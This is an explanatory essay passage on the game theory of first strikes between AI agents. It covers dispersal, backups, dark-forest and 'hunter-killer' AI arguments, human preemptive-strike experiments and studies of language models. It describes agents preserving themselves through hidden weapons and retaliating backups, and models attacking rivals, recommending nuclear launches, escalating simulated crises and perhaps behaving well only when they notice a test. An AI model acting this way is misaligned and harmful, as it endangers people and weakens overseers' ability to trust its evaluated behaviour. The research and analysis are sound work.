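An agent can lower s, the chance that a strike leaves it unable to retaliate, by spreading its weapons over several sites instead of buying more. Suppose a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the weapons at any one site, and any surviving site can retaliate. If the attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently, s is 0.95 with one site, 0.77 with five and 0.54 with twelve. Twelve sites are just enough to make restraint dominant. If each extra site added 0.1 to upkeep, the eleven extra sites would add 1.1, far less than the 4.5 of added upkeep at which attacking would become worthwhile.

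Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents, because all twelve sites may run the same software. If there is a 30 per cent chance that one flaw would disable them all, s is 0.68. To reduce that risk, the agent would need to run different software at different sites, which would be more expensive to maintain and might create new flaws.

Backups are cheap, but a stored copy protects its owner without threatening the attacker. Suppose each agent has a backup that would preserve enough of what it values to be worth 3 if the agent were destroyed. At s = 0.8, an agent struck while holding back would get 4.4 on average instead of 2. But striking a restrained rival would also yield more, 9.2 instead of 8.6, because the attacker would have its own backup if the strike failed. The highest chance of attack at which an agent would still hold back would fall slightly, from 33 to 30 per cent.

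Backups can replace some weapons only if they lower s, which requires them to be able to retaliate without help. Such backups would need guarding, so they would take more resources to maintain than backups that can't retaliate, and they might mistake a loss of contact for an attack.

Defences that cannot be used to attack, such as an AI system's repairs to its own security flaws, look like a safer investment. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that a defender will eventually repair every flaw in a fixed list if repairs last and each remaining flaw has some minimum chance of being found in every round. With 100 flaws and at least a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in a round, the chance that any remain after 180 rounds is less than 1 per cent.

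But if new abilities keep adding flaws, the defender may eventually repair each one and still always have at least one left. Majumdar and Chavan also calculate the cheapest combination of finding flaws early and recovering quickly that would persuade an attacker not to search for them. Their examples are attacks that make AI systems misbehave or reveal private information. An attacker that fears for its survival might keep searching even when the expense would deter a thief.

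Good defence can also protect an aggressor from retaliation. At s = 0.8, a shield that gave a failed attacker an even chance of surviving retaliation would raise the average payoff of striking a restrained rival from 8.6 to 9.6. If both agents had such shields and these reduced s to 0.6, the payoff would be only 8.2, so the shields would discourage attacks overall. An agent that repairs its own software may also learn how to attack a rival that runs similar code.

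Purely defensive spending can also be large. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) finds that a defender may spend more on a conflict than its attacker does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces then deter attack. They do worst at an intermediate balance, and better again as the advantage shifts further towards attack.

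### Disarming together or alone

Maintaining a deterrent can be worthwhile even when peace would probably have lasted without it. At s = 0.8 with no upkeep, an agent's expected payoff is about 8.3 if the chance of mutual attack is one in three. If upkeep by both agents reduced s to 0.5 and made restraint dominant, each would do better by spending up to 1.7 on it.

Once both agents are spending on the ability to retaliate, they may be able to save by reducing their arms together. Suppose each spends 2 and s is 0.5. If both could cut this to 1 without changing s, each would gain 1 and peace would be just as secure. But if the cuts raised s to 0.7, restraint would no longer be dominant. Each agent would still get 9 from peace instead of 8, but it would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 48 per cent. The safest cuts are to weapons useful mainly for a first strike, since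 removing them lowers both s and upkeep.

An agent that makes cuts alone takes a much greater risk. Suppose A keeps its weapons but stops hiding and guarding them, and B's chance of destroying A in a first strike rises from 50 to 95 per cent. B gets 10.4 from attacking but only 8 from peace, because it still has to spend 2 on protecting itself from A. Most of B's gain from attacking comes from no longer having to spend that 2. A saves 2, but if B attacks, A can expect only 0.5 if it holds back and 2.25 if it attacks too, so giving up its protection also gives A a reason to strike.

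If A scrapped its weapons as well, B would have nothing to fear and could stop maintaining its ability to retaliate. Peace would then be worth 10 to B, but attacking A would be worth 10.9, because A could not retaliate even if the attack failed.

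## Does the possible presence of others change the answer?

Every calculation so far assumes that A and B are alone. If other agents may be watching, one of them could attack A for striking B, or for holding back, and another could come to A's aid. There are two arguments that the presence of others makes striking first more urgent.

### The dark forest and the lone aggressor

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) depicts a universe full of civilisations that hide from one another like armed hunters in a wood. A character derives this from two axioms: survival is every civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. He adds that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and that a weak one may suddenly overtake a strong one. He concludes that someone will destroy any civilisation that reveals itself, so each should stay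 silent and attack first if it finds a neighbour.

The weak premise is the unstated assumption that shooting is safe. If the forest is full of hidden hunters, a shot may reveal the shooter's position to them. Chao Yu made this objection in 2015, writing that "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter" (quoted in Dam, 2026, *First Attack, Final Offensive*). The novel's plot depends on the same danger. Its hero stops an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the invaders' position, because they expect that some stranger would then destroy them.

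Janne Korhonen quantified the danger of attacking in 2013, as Dam also reports. An attacker must identify its target, hit it, destroy it, and avoid retaliation from any civilisation it hasn't detected. If it is 95 per cent sure of each step, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

In the illustrative model, possible witnesses discourage attacks made for gain much more than attacks made out of fear. Suppose that, with probability w, an unseen witness is present and destroys any agent that chooses to strike, but leaves restrained agents alone. At s = 0.95, striking a peaceful rival is worth 10.4 − 11.4w, so a 3.5 per cent chance of such a witness is enough to remove the gain over restraint. At s = 0.8, a 10 per cent chance raises the risk of attack that A can tolerate from 33 to 52 per cent. But if A is certain at s = 0.95 that B is about to strike, it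 will hold back only if w is above 75 per cent.

The other argument, by A. Nobody, is about a "hunter-killer" AI built to destroy all its rivals. He accepts that AIs could find ways to cooperate, but only if each trusts that no other will defect. He thinks some state or company will inevitably build a hunter-killer, and that every other AI must then attack first, even if 99 per cent of them would prefer to cooperate.

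A 1 per cent chance of meeting an aggressor is far below the 33 per cent that an agent can tolerate at s = 0.8. In the stag hunt, a 1 per cent chance justifies a strike by itself only when s is above about 0.913. Fear can spread from a few aggressors to everyone else, but only if enough agents are already close to attacking, and the essay gives no reason to expect that.

Striking the wrong agent also leaves the hunter alive. Suppose A is one of 100 agents and one of the other 99 is a hunter, but A cannot tell which. If A strikes one of them at random with s = 0.8, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of destroying the hunter and a 20 per cent chance of failing and being destroyed in return. If A can identify the hunter, it has no need to attack the others.

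A. Nobody adds that the hunter must be the most advanced AI of all, since a weaker one could not reliably eliminate stronger ones. It would also need an s of 0.993 to have even odds of destroying 99 rivals in a row. These requirements don't show that anyone could build such a hunter. If one did exist, the weaker agents' strikes on it would probably fail, so those agents would have more reason to combine against it than to destroy each other. A. Nobody's historical example, the spread of nuclear weapons, shows states arming in response to a rival, but no nuclear-armed state has used the weapons against another.

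### Would a crowd of strangers prevent an attack?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about contact with extraterrestrial civilisations. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that such contact could lead to a Hobbesian trap because the two sides could not understand each other. The paper adopts the view that words get their meaning from use in a shared context. On this view, people can learn a wholly unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do. Signals between stars come without context and take too long for such interaction.

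Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis therefore expect fear to push both sides towards attacking, the risk-dominant choice. Their analysis, which they call informal, is based on a two-player model of the Cold War. In a line that Dam quotes, they add that it "might be premature" to conclude that humans ought to strike first. Two AI agents trained on the same human writing would not have the translation problem, but they could still distrust each other.

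Jebari and Asker (2024) reply in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the problem should be modelled with more than two players. If humans observed one civilisation nearby, they should infer that many others exist unobserved. Since none of these has attacked, something may be preventing attacks. If both sides reason this way, each will think the other unlikely to strike, so neither will strike first out of fear.

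The inference from one neighbour to many is plausible, because if civilisations were rare, the nearest would probably be far away. The inference from many neighbours to safety is weaker. Perhaps nobody has attacked humans because nobody has found them, which Liu's hunters would also predict. Destroyed civilisations cannot report what happened to them, so survivors will tend to underestimate the danger. The argument also requires both sides to draw the same conclusion, and an unidentified mechanism may not make either side confident enough to hold back.

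The presence of more agents may do little to protect one that all the others want destroyed. In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, a formal analysis of Liu's novels, Navarro and Pereau model one such case as a *volunteer's dilemma*. Every civilisation that discovers a planet wants it destroyed but would rather another civilisation did it. Suppose each gains 10 if the planet is destroyed, and the attacker loses 1 by launching the attack.

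| Civilisations that find the planet | Chance that each one attacks | Chance that at least one attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 92% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 90% |

As the number of civilisations grows, each becomes much less likely to attack, but the planet is hardly any safer. Dam quotes the general result that the chance of an attack approaches 1 − c/v, where v is the benefit and c is the cost.

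### When nobody knows who else is there

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks how far an answer based on two known agents still holds if there may be others. He calls the list of agents that might act a *roster*, and describes it as *open* when no agent can know that its own list is complete. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments he examined, including Kuusela and Roy's simulations of civilisations in space, assume a known set of players. He did not choose the sixteen by any rule, so the proportion means little. The illustrative model also assumes a known set of players.

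In Dam's model, an agent has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent wants only to survive, and the value of a choice is the expected number of time steps that begin while it still exists. Agents it has not observed may attack it, help it, or strike the agent it has located.

Other agents may also react to what A does. If A strikes B, it might provoke a witness that values B's survival or reveal itself to a predator, but it might also win the help of an agent that feared B. Holding back could attract an ally or leave A exposed to attack. A can't rule out any of these reactions from what it knows about B.

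The main example has three steps. B is a known aggressor that will attack A in every step after the first, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying A. A's strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying B. Because of other dangers, A has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step, even if nobody attacks it.

- *A strikes.* It is certain to exist at the start of the first step and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second. B survives to attack in the second step only 10 per cent of the time, so A's chance of reaching the third is 73 per cent. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63 steps.
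- *A does neither.* Its chance of reaching the second step is again 90 per cent, but B then attacks, and A's chance of reaching the third is less than 1 per cent. The total is 1.91 steps.

If nobody else acts, striking is better by 0.722 steps. Now imagine the unseen agents least favourable to a strike. They destroy B before it can attack, protect A almost perfectly if it held back, and almost certainly destroy it if it struck. Holding back then gives A nearly 2.8 steps and striking nearly 1.9, a difference of 0.9. If w is the probability that these agents exist, striking remains better as long as

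0.722(1 − w) > 0.9w, which means w is at most about 0.445.

Dam proves that no other unseen agents could do more to reverse the comparison. Striking is therefore the better choice if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent, whatever else A believes about them. This limit depends on how far ahead A looks and on whether unseen agents might help.

| Steps after the first | Unseen agents may help or attack | Unseen agents never help A |
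|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 47.3% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 47.4% |

The fall to 3.9 per cent comes entirely from possible helpers. Over two hundred steps, striking extends A's survival by only about 7 steps on average, because other dangers will probably destroy it early. A perfect protector could add nearly 180 more steps, but few agents could count on meeting one. If help could only raise A's chance of surviving each step from 90 to 95 per cent, Dam's formula for weaker help would put the limit at about 30 per cent.

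Distance also matters because it can delay replies from unseen agents. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 39.8 to 76.8 per cent if no unseen agent can reply before the fifth step. Civilisations many light years apart might have such a delay, but software agents on one network probably would not.

### What the theorem does and does not imply

Above the limit, whether A does better to strike or hold back depends on what it believes about the unseen agents. If A thought strangers were as likely to reward a strike as to punish it, the two possibilities would roughly cancel, and A would still do better to strike the aggressor.

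Arguments for restraint have the same weakness. Dam proves that the limit is below one half for all three choices when unseen agents may help and can reply at once. In the illustrative model, restraint is dominant at s = 0.2, but holding back against a peaceful rival is better under every belief only while the chance that an outsider acts is below about 44 per cent. Above that, striking could be better if A believes that an outsider would destroy agents that hold back and protect those that strike. Dam therefore recommends no course of action.

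Collaboration can do better when strangers might attack but would never help than when they might do either. Suppose B returns A's collaboration and together they are certain to get through every step. Across sixty later steps, collaborating is then better for A than neither collaborating nor attacking whenever A puts the chance of outside action at 85 per cent or less. If strangers might also help, that limit falls to 46 per cent.

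The theorem has an exception for an agent that knows every alternative would destroy it. An agent facing a known aggressor doesn't meet this condition, because the attack might fail or somebody else might destroy the aggressor first.

The model also assumes that the unseen agents are willing to help and does not explain why. Under the theorem, an agent that has proved striking is best against B alone still cannot be certain that it should strike, because it must judge how likely others are to intervene, and on whose side.

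### How a strike can turn an attacker away

Dam shows how striking B could protect A even from a stranger that has no fear of A, through what he calls *displacement*. Suppose that a strong hunter and a weak hunter can each attack once, and A has noticed neither. The strong one has found A, and its attack would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The weak one doesn't know where A is, and its attack would succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

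If A does nothing, the strong hunter attacks it, because attacking A has an expected value of 0.891 to the hunter and attacking elsewhere has 0.847. If A strikes B, the strike reveals A to the weak hunter, which attacks A first. The strong hunter then sees a greater chance that A will already be gone, so the expected value of attacking A falls to 0.803 and it attacks elsewhere. On average, A survives for 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes B and 1.97 if it does nothing, even though A threatens neither hunter and B was never going to attack.

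The example works only if the strong hunter's alternative is worth between 0.803 and 0.891, the weak hunter attacks first, and the strong hunter knows that it will. A could hardly plan on all three. But the example proves that a strike can drive a stranger away even if the stranger has nothing to fear from the striker, so the theorem does not have to assume this.

### Several targets and a common threat

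When several agents face the same aggressor, each may prefer to let another deal with it. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, models targets that can neutralise raiders before the raiders attack. The targets differ in how attractive they are to raid, and each decides for itself whether to act. He finds that the fewest raids take place when the least attractive target decides first.

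For example, suppose there are two raiders and two targets, one rich and one poor. Each raider can make one raid and prefers the rich target if nobody has raided it yet. Each target can neutralise one raider at a small loss to itself.

- *The poor target decides first.* If it neutralises a raider, the other will go for the rich target, which then has reason to neutralise that one. No raids take place.
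- *The rich target decides first.* If it neutralises a raider, the poor target is safe and does nothing, so the remaining raider still attacks the rich one. The rich target gains nothing by acting, so it doesn't. The poor target then removes one raider to save itself, and the other raids the rich target.

The claim that one hunter would force every other AI to attack does not hold in this example. With a single raider, only the rich target has a reason to strike, and it strikes the raider, not the other target. A hunter that meant to destroy everyone in turn would threaten them all, but each could still hope that another would stop it first. The danger would then be that too few agents attacked the hunter, not that they all attacked each other.

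## What have people and AI models done in such games?

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and theory alone doesn't determine which one frightened players will reach. Experimenters have tried to find out by having people play small versions of the encounter for money instead of survival. Others have given similar choices to AI models, which have nothing at stake.

### A single chance to strike

The closest laboratory match to the meeting of A and B is the *preemptive strike game*, which Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced in 2013. Two strangers play once, at separate computers, starting with 1,500 yen each. For about a minute, either may press a button. The first press takes 100 yen from the person who pressed and 1,000 from the other, and disables the other's button. If neither presses, both keep their 1,500 yen.

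In the game used in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), a player who presses a button to strike the other ends up with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500. Nobody therefore has a reason to strike out of greed, which leaves fear or a spiteful wish to end up ahead of the other person. To separate these two motives, the experimenters had some participants face an opponent who had no button. Only 1 of these 26 participants struck, compared with nearly half of those whose opponent could strike too.

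The contrast is good evidence that fear caused most of the attacks. It also supports the idea that an agent that visibly gives up its ability to strike will frighten fewer rivals into attacking. But the sample was only 26 people, so the true rate of attack on harmless opponents could be close to 20 per cent. The harmless opponents also had nothing worth taking, so the experiment didn't test whether people attack a harmless rival when they gain by destroying it, as an agent does at s = 0.95 in the illustrative model.

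The game is a stag hunt even though a first strike never fails, because a successful striker wins nothing. Suppose that a strike takes c from the striker and d from the victim, and that the two players are equally fast. A player who cares only about average winnings should hold back if the chance that the other will press is below

2c / (c + d).

With c at 100 and d at 1,000, that limit is 18 per cent. If half of all players press, pressing earns 1,175 yen on average and holding back earns 1,000. The frightened players were therefore right to press, given how many others did.

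Later experiments changed the amounts.

| Experiment | Striker loses | Victim loses | Tolerable chance of attack | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, strangers | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Nearly 50% |
| 2013, players sorted into groups | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | About 30% |
| 2016, one person against one | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | 42% |
| 2017, players sorted into groups | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

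*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reported an experiment with 176 participants at Hokkaido University. Their tolerable chance of attack was one in three, the same as A's at s = 0.8. Only 19 per cent struck, so holding back earned more on average, about 903 yen against 861 for striking. At that rate, neither player would strike in about 65 per cent of randomly matched pairs.

The payoffs don't explain the whole pattern. Restraint was safest in 2016, yet more people struck then than in 2017. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the 2016 figure comes from 50 people and has a margin of error of about 14 points. The 2016 players also had to spend five minutes deciding before they could press, which may have given them time to worry.

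The danger also depended on the makeup of the population. In 2017, 30 per cent of men struck but only 5 per cent of women. Someone who knew these rates could have judged the danger much better than someone who knew only the average, but the players chose without knowing whom they faced.

The experimenters sorted the players into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and told each player only which group their opponent belonged to. People felt somewhat closer to their own group, but that was evidently not enough to make them feel safe, because they struck its members exactly as often as they struck outsiders. In 2013 the rates were 29 and 32 per cent, which is also no real difference.

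### When three people face one

Mifune and colleagues tested whether groups would be more aggressive than individuals. Each side was either one person or three people who discussed the decision in a soundproof room and made a single choice. Everyone had 500 yen, and the losses applied to each member. Individuals and groups each made 50 decisions, and the published test statistics imply the following rates.

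| Who decided | Whom they faced | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 42% |
| One person | Three people | 34% |
| Three people | One person | 72% |
| Three people | Three people | 44% |

Groups that faced a single person attacked at the highest rate. The researchers had expected people to fear groups and therefore attack them more often.

These groups seem to have misjudged their opponents. A group did better on average by holding back if fewer than 40 per cent of lone players struck, and only 34 per cent did. Most lone players made the opposite mistake and held back. Because 72 per cent of groups struck, a lone player got about 292 yen by striking and 212 by holding back.

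Mifune and colleagues suggest two explanations. A lone player's strike took 1,200 yen from a group in total, while a group's strike took only 400 from a lone player, so groups may have thought they had more to lose. Or the groups may have assumed that someone facing three people would strike out of terror. In the second explanation, the groups reason like Schelling's burglar, who shoots because he thinks the householder is afraid of him. The researchers didn't ask players what they expected, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

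### What happens when weapons are visible

The preemptive strike game is the only truly one-shot experiment with people described here. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a longer version, the *first-strike game*, in which two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player can disable the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and can never strike back. The striker gains no money from striking.

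Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite, and mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that up to 80 per cent of participants struck. They then added an arms race to the game.

In the new game, 228 students in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. In any round, a player could pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earnings so far and 90 per cent of later ones. If the two had equal numbers, the strike ruined both players. If the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker.

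The students bought rockets and struck, at rates that depended heavily on which version of the game they played. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never do either.

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets | Average in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rockets, equal start | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 | A$10.38 |
| Hidden rockets, equal start | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 | A$7.96 |
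| Visible rockets, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 | A$3.17 |
| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 | A$3.63 |

When rockets were visible, most players who saw that they were ahead attacked. One player gained a lead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and in 13 of these the leader struck, usually at once. Three of the strikes came in the last round, when the leader had nothing left to fear, so not every attack was self-defence. In the 12 pairs where neither player gained a lead, both bought a rocket every round and neither struck.

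When rockets were hidden, one player in each of 16 pairs gained a lead, but none of these leaders struck. A leader didn't know it was ahead, and a strike against an equal or stronger opponent would have ruined it. In the three pairs where someone did strike, the arsenals were equal and both players lost everything. One of the strikers later called the strike a mistake.

This complicates the case for awareness. An agent that can count its rival's weapons can estimate s more accurately, but it may then see an opportunity to attack. In the illustrative model, suppose that s is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95. An agent that knows the value of s will attack even a peaceful rival when s is 0.95. Without that knowledge, it has to plan for the average, 0.8, at which attacking a peaceful rival is worth 8.6 and peace is worth 10, so it has no incentive to attack a peaceful rival.

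Hiding weapons doesn't always help, though. If s were equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.95, an agent that didn't know which would act on the average, 0.925, and attack in both cases. An informed agent would be tempted to attack only when s was 0.95.

The students with hidden rockets also knew that their opponents could have bought some. Uncertainty about the size of an arsenal deterred them, which is different from a deterrent that nobody suspects, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Players spent about as much on hidden rockets as on visible ones, presumably as insurance. Pairs that stayed peaceful spent less when rockets were hidden, but that comparison leaves out the pairs in which a strike ended the arms race early.

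### Unequal strength and trade

A head start of half a rocket made strikes more common, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 30 players with the head start struck in the first round, before the weaker player could act. These nine decisions are the closest thing in the experiment to a single encounter, but the strikers were trying to remove a danger that would arise in later rounds.

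A small lead was more dangerous than a large one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a rocket apart, close enough for the weaker to overtake the stronger with one purchase. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one player had built a lead of at least one and a half rockets. This fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's finding that unequal strength can help keep the peace, as long as the stronger side feels secure. Players who were less inclined to strike may also have had more time to build a lead.

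In the version with trade, the players could also bargain each round over how to divide A$7. If they agreed, each took the agreed share instead of any lottery winnings. Nearly nine in ten bargains gave each player A$3.50, more than the lottery could pay. A strike ended future trade, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade between humans and AI would predict this effect, but the effect depended on the players meeting again. Trade had no clear effect on spending, and players with a profitable partner still bought rockets.

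### AI models in one-shot dilemmas

Nobody appears to have published a test of the preemptive strike game on AI models, but several research groups have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in games that resemble it in some respects. The models include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-shot scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks, giving each the structure of a standard game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

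In the main test, each model chose for both sides. The table shows how often the two choices produced the best total result, which in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt means both sides cooperated.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
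| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Models differ greatly in how often they cooperate, and the differences don't follow any simple measure of ability. In theory, cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did cooperate more often in the stag hunt, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps these two responded more to the moral content of the stories than to the payoffs.

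Cobben and colleagues also changed how they presented the games, and the results support that reading. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best total results in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time.

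The same models could look fairly cooperative or almost entirely uncooperative, depending on how the experimenters described the game. A bare table of payoffs looks like a textbook exercise, and the models' training data is full of textbooks in which the correct answer is to defect. A story about autonomous weapons may instead lead the models to draw on writing about the dangers of arms races. Neither version shows what a model would do if it controlled real weapons and its own survival were at risk.

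A model might also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues checked the written reasoning of ten models and found signs of this in about 0.3 per cent of cases. The true rate could be higher, because a model may not write down everything that influences its choice.

Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that institutions such as mediators, messages and binding contracts were available. A trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side helped most, raising the share of outcomes with the best total result by 31 percentage points across all the games. Messages and contracts helped overall but did harm in Chicken. Once a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight on. Both sides reasoned this way, as can happen in a commitment race, so head-on crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages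 and 38 per cent with contracts.

### Do models cooperate with their own kind?

According to the argument from symmetry, an agent should not attack its own copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a version of this argument by telling each of nine models how similar it is to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent.

In the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with no similarity reported, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Hofstadter's friends were more divided. When similarity was reported, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent, switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

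An evidential agent at s = 0.95 would switch at a similar point, once a matching choice was about 66 per cent likely. The resemblance is suggestive, but the threshold depends on the payoffs, and a similarity score isn't the probability of a matching choice. Two models could be 70 per cent similar by some measure and still choose differently every time.

Other results make it less likely that the models reasoned carefully about correlation. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was described in terms of how different the players were instead of how similar. Versions of Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they knew only that a similarity score existed, but not what it was. The mention of similarity may have suggested to them that they were expected to cooperate.

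If models do respond to claims of similarity, an enemy could exploit this. The reported scores were only statements in a prompt, so a model that holds back because it read "90 per cent similar" would also hold back against an impostor that sent the same message. People in the preemptive strike game were harder to reassure. They attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders, although the groups were based on a shared taste in paintings, which is much weaker evidence of similarity than shared code.

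### Do models strike first?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closest to testing a first strike between AI models. Two copies of a model choose at the same time between "attack" and "do nothing". If either attacks, the game ends; otherwise it continues to another period. The models are told only the ranking of the outcomes, which is that of a prisoner's dilemma.

Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games of each version, which makes 80 games per version.

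| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The agents usually attacked in the first period or not at all, so that period is a rough substitute for a single encounter. One important difference is that an agent that expects more periods has an extra reason not to attack.

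Claude Sonnet never went to war in the first version, while the other three models did in 52 of their 60 games. In its written reasoning, Sonnet described peace as a way to test whether a cooperative pattern could develop. But when it knew that there would be exactly ten periods, all 20 of its games ended in war. Its restraint seems to have depended on the possibility of further periods, which A and B don't have because they meet only once.

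Allowing messages appears to have reduced war. Almost all the wars began in the first period, before the agents could read each other's messages, so the fall in first-period wars from 51 to 33 can't have come from anything they told each other. The prospect of talking, or just the mention of it in the prompt, must have been enough. In 27 of the 34 wars in the version with messages, only one side attacked, so the side that held back had trusted the other and lost.

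The reasoning that the models wrote before choosing often used the vocabulary of game theory. GPT-5 called attacking the "risk-dominant choice", and Gemini wrote that it would work backwards from the last period. If a model was trained on the theory of the game, its behaviour isn't an independent test of that theory, because it may reflect what the model learned about how rational players act.

The experiment also can't show whether agents attacked from fear or greed, because an attacker did better whatever the other agent chose. To do so, it would need payoffs that give an attacker nothing to gain and a comparison with an opponent that can't attack, as in Simunovic and colleagues' experiment with people.

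### Attacking a rival that cannot strike back

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested something like the second of these. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack would destroy the rival and win the game with no risk. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to discuss it when asked directly, and ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. These are some of the launch rates in English.

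| Model | Country is losing | Country is level | Country is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the country would have won without launching. Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 also launched every time in that situation, and Gemini Flash 3 did so 79 per cent of the time.

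The models faced a very different choice from the 1 person in 26 who struck a harmless opponent. Striking reduced that person's winnings, whereas launching guaranteed the models the win that they were told their leaders expected. The prompt also deliberately left out civilians, suffering and ethics. A launch therefore shows that a model will use extreme means in a game to pursue the goal it was given, but not whether it would strike out of fear.

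Some models launched less often when Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese. Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero when its country was already winning, and from 93 to 17 per cent when its country was level. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent when its country was winning. The models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

The language a model reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the question. In a further test, Claude Sonnet played a country that was winning. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that the difference may arise because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, though he couldn't inspect the training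 data.

These changes are as large as many of the differences between the games in this section, so it is hard to treat a model's "attack rate" as a fixed property. They also make it harder for an agent to predict a rival. Even if A had tested an exact copy of B hundreds of times, the results could be misleading if B's instructions were worded differently.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six crises, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 crises and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender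 to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the crises. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases random accidents in the simulation escalated severe choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and attacks, where he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use.

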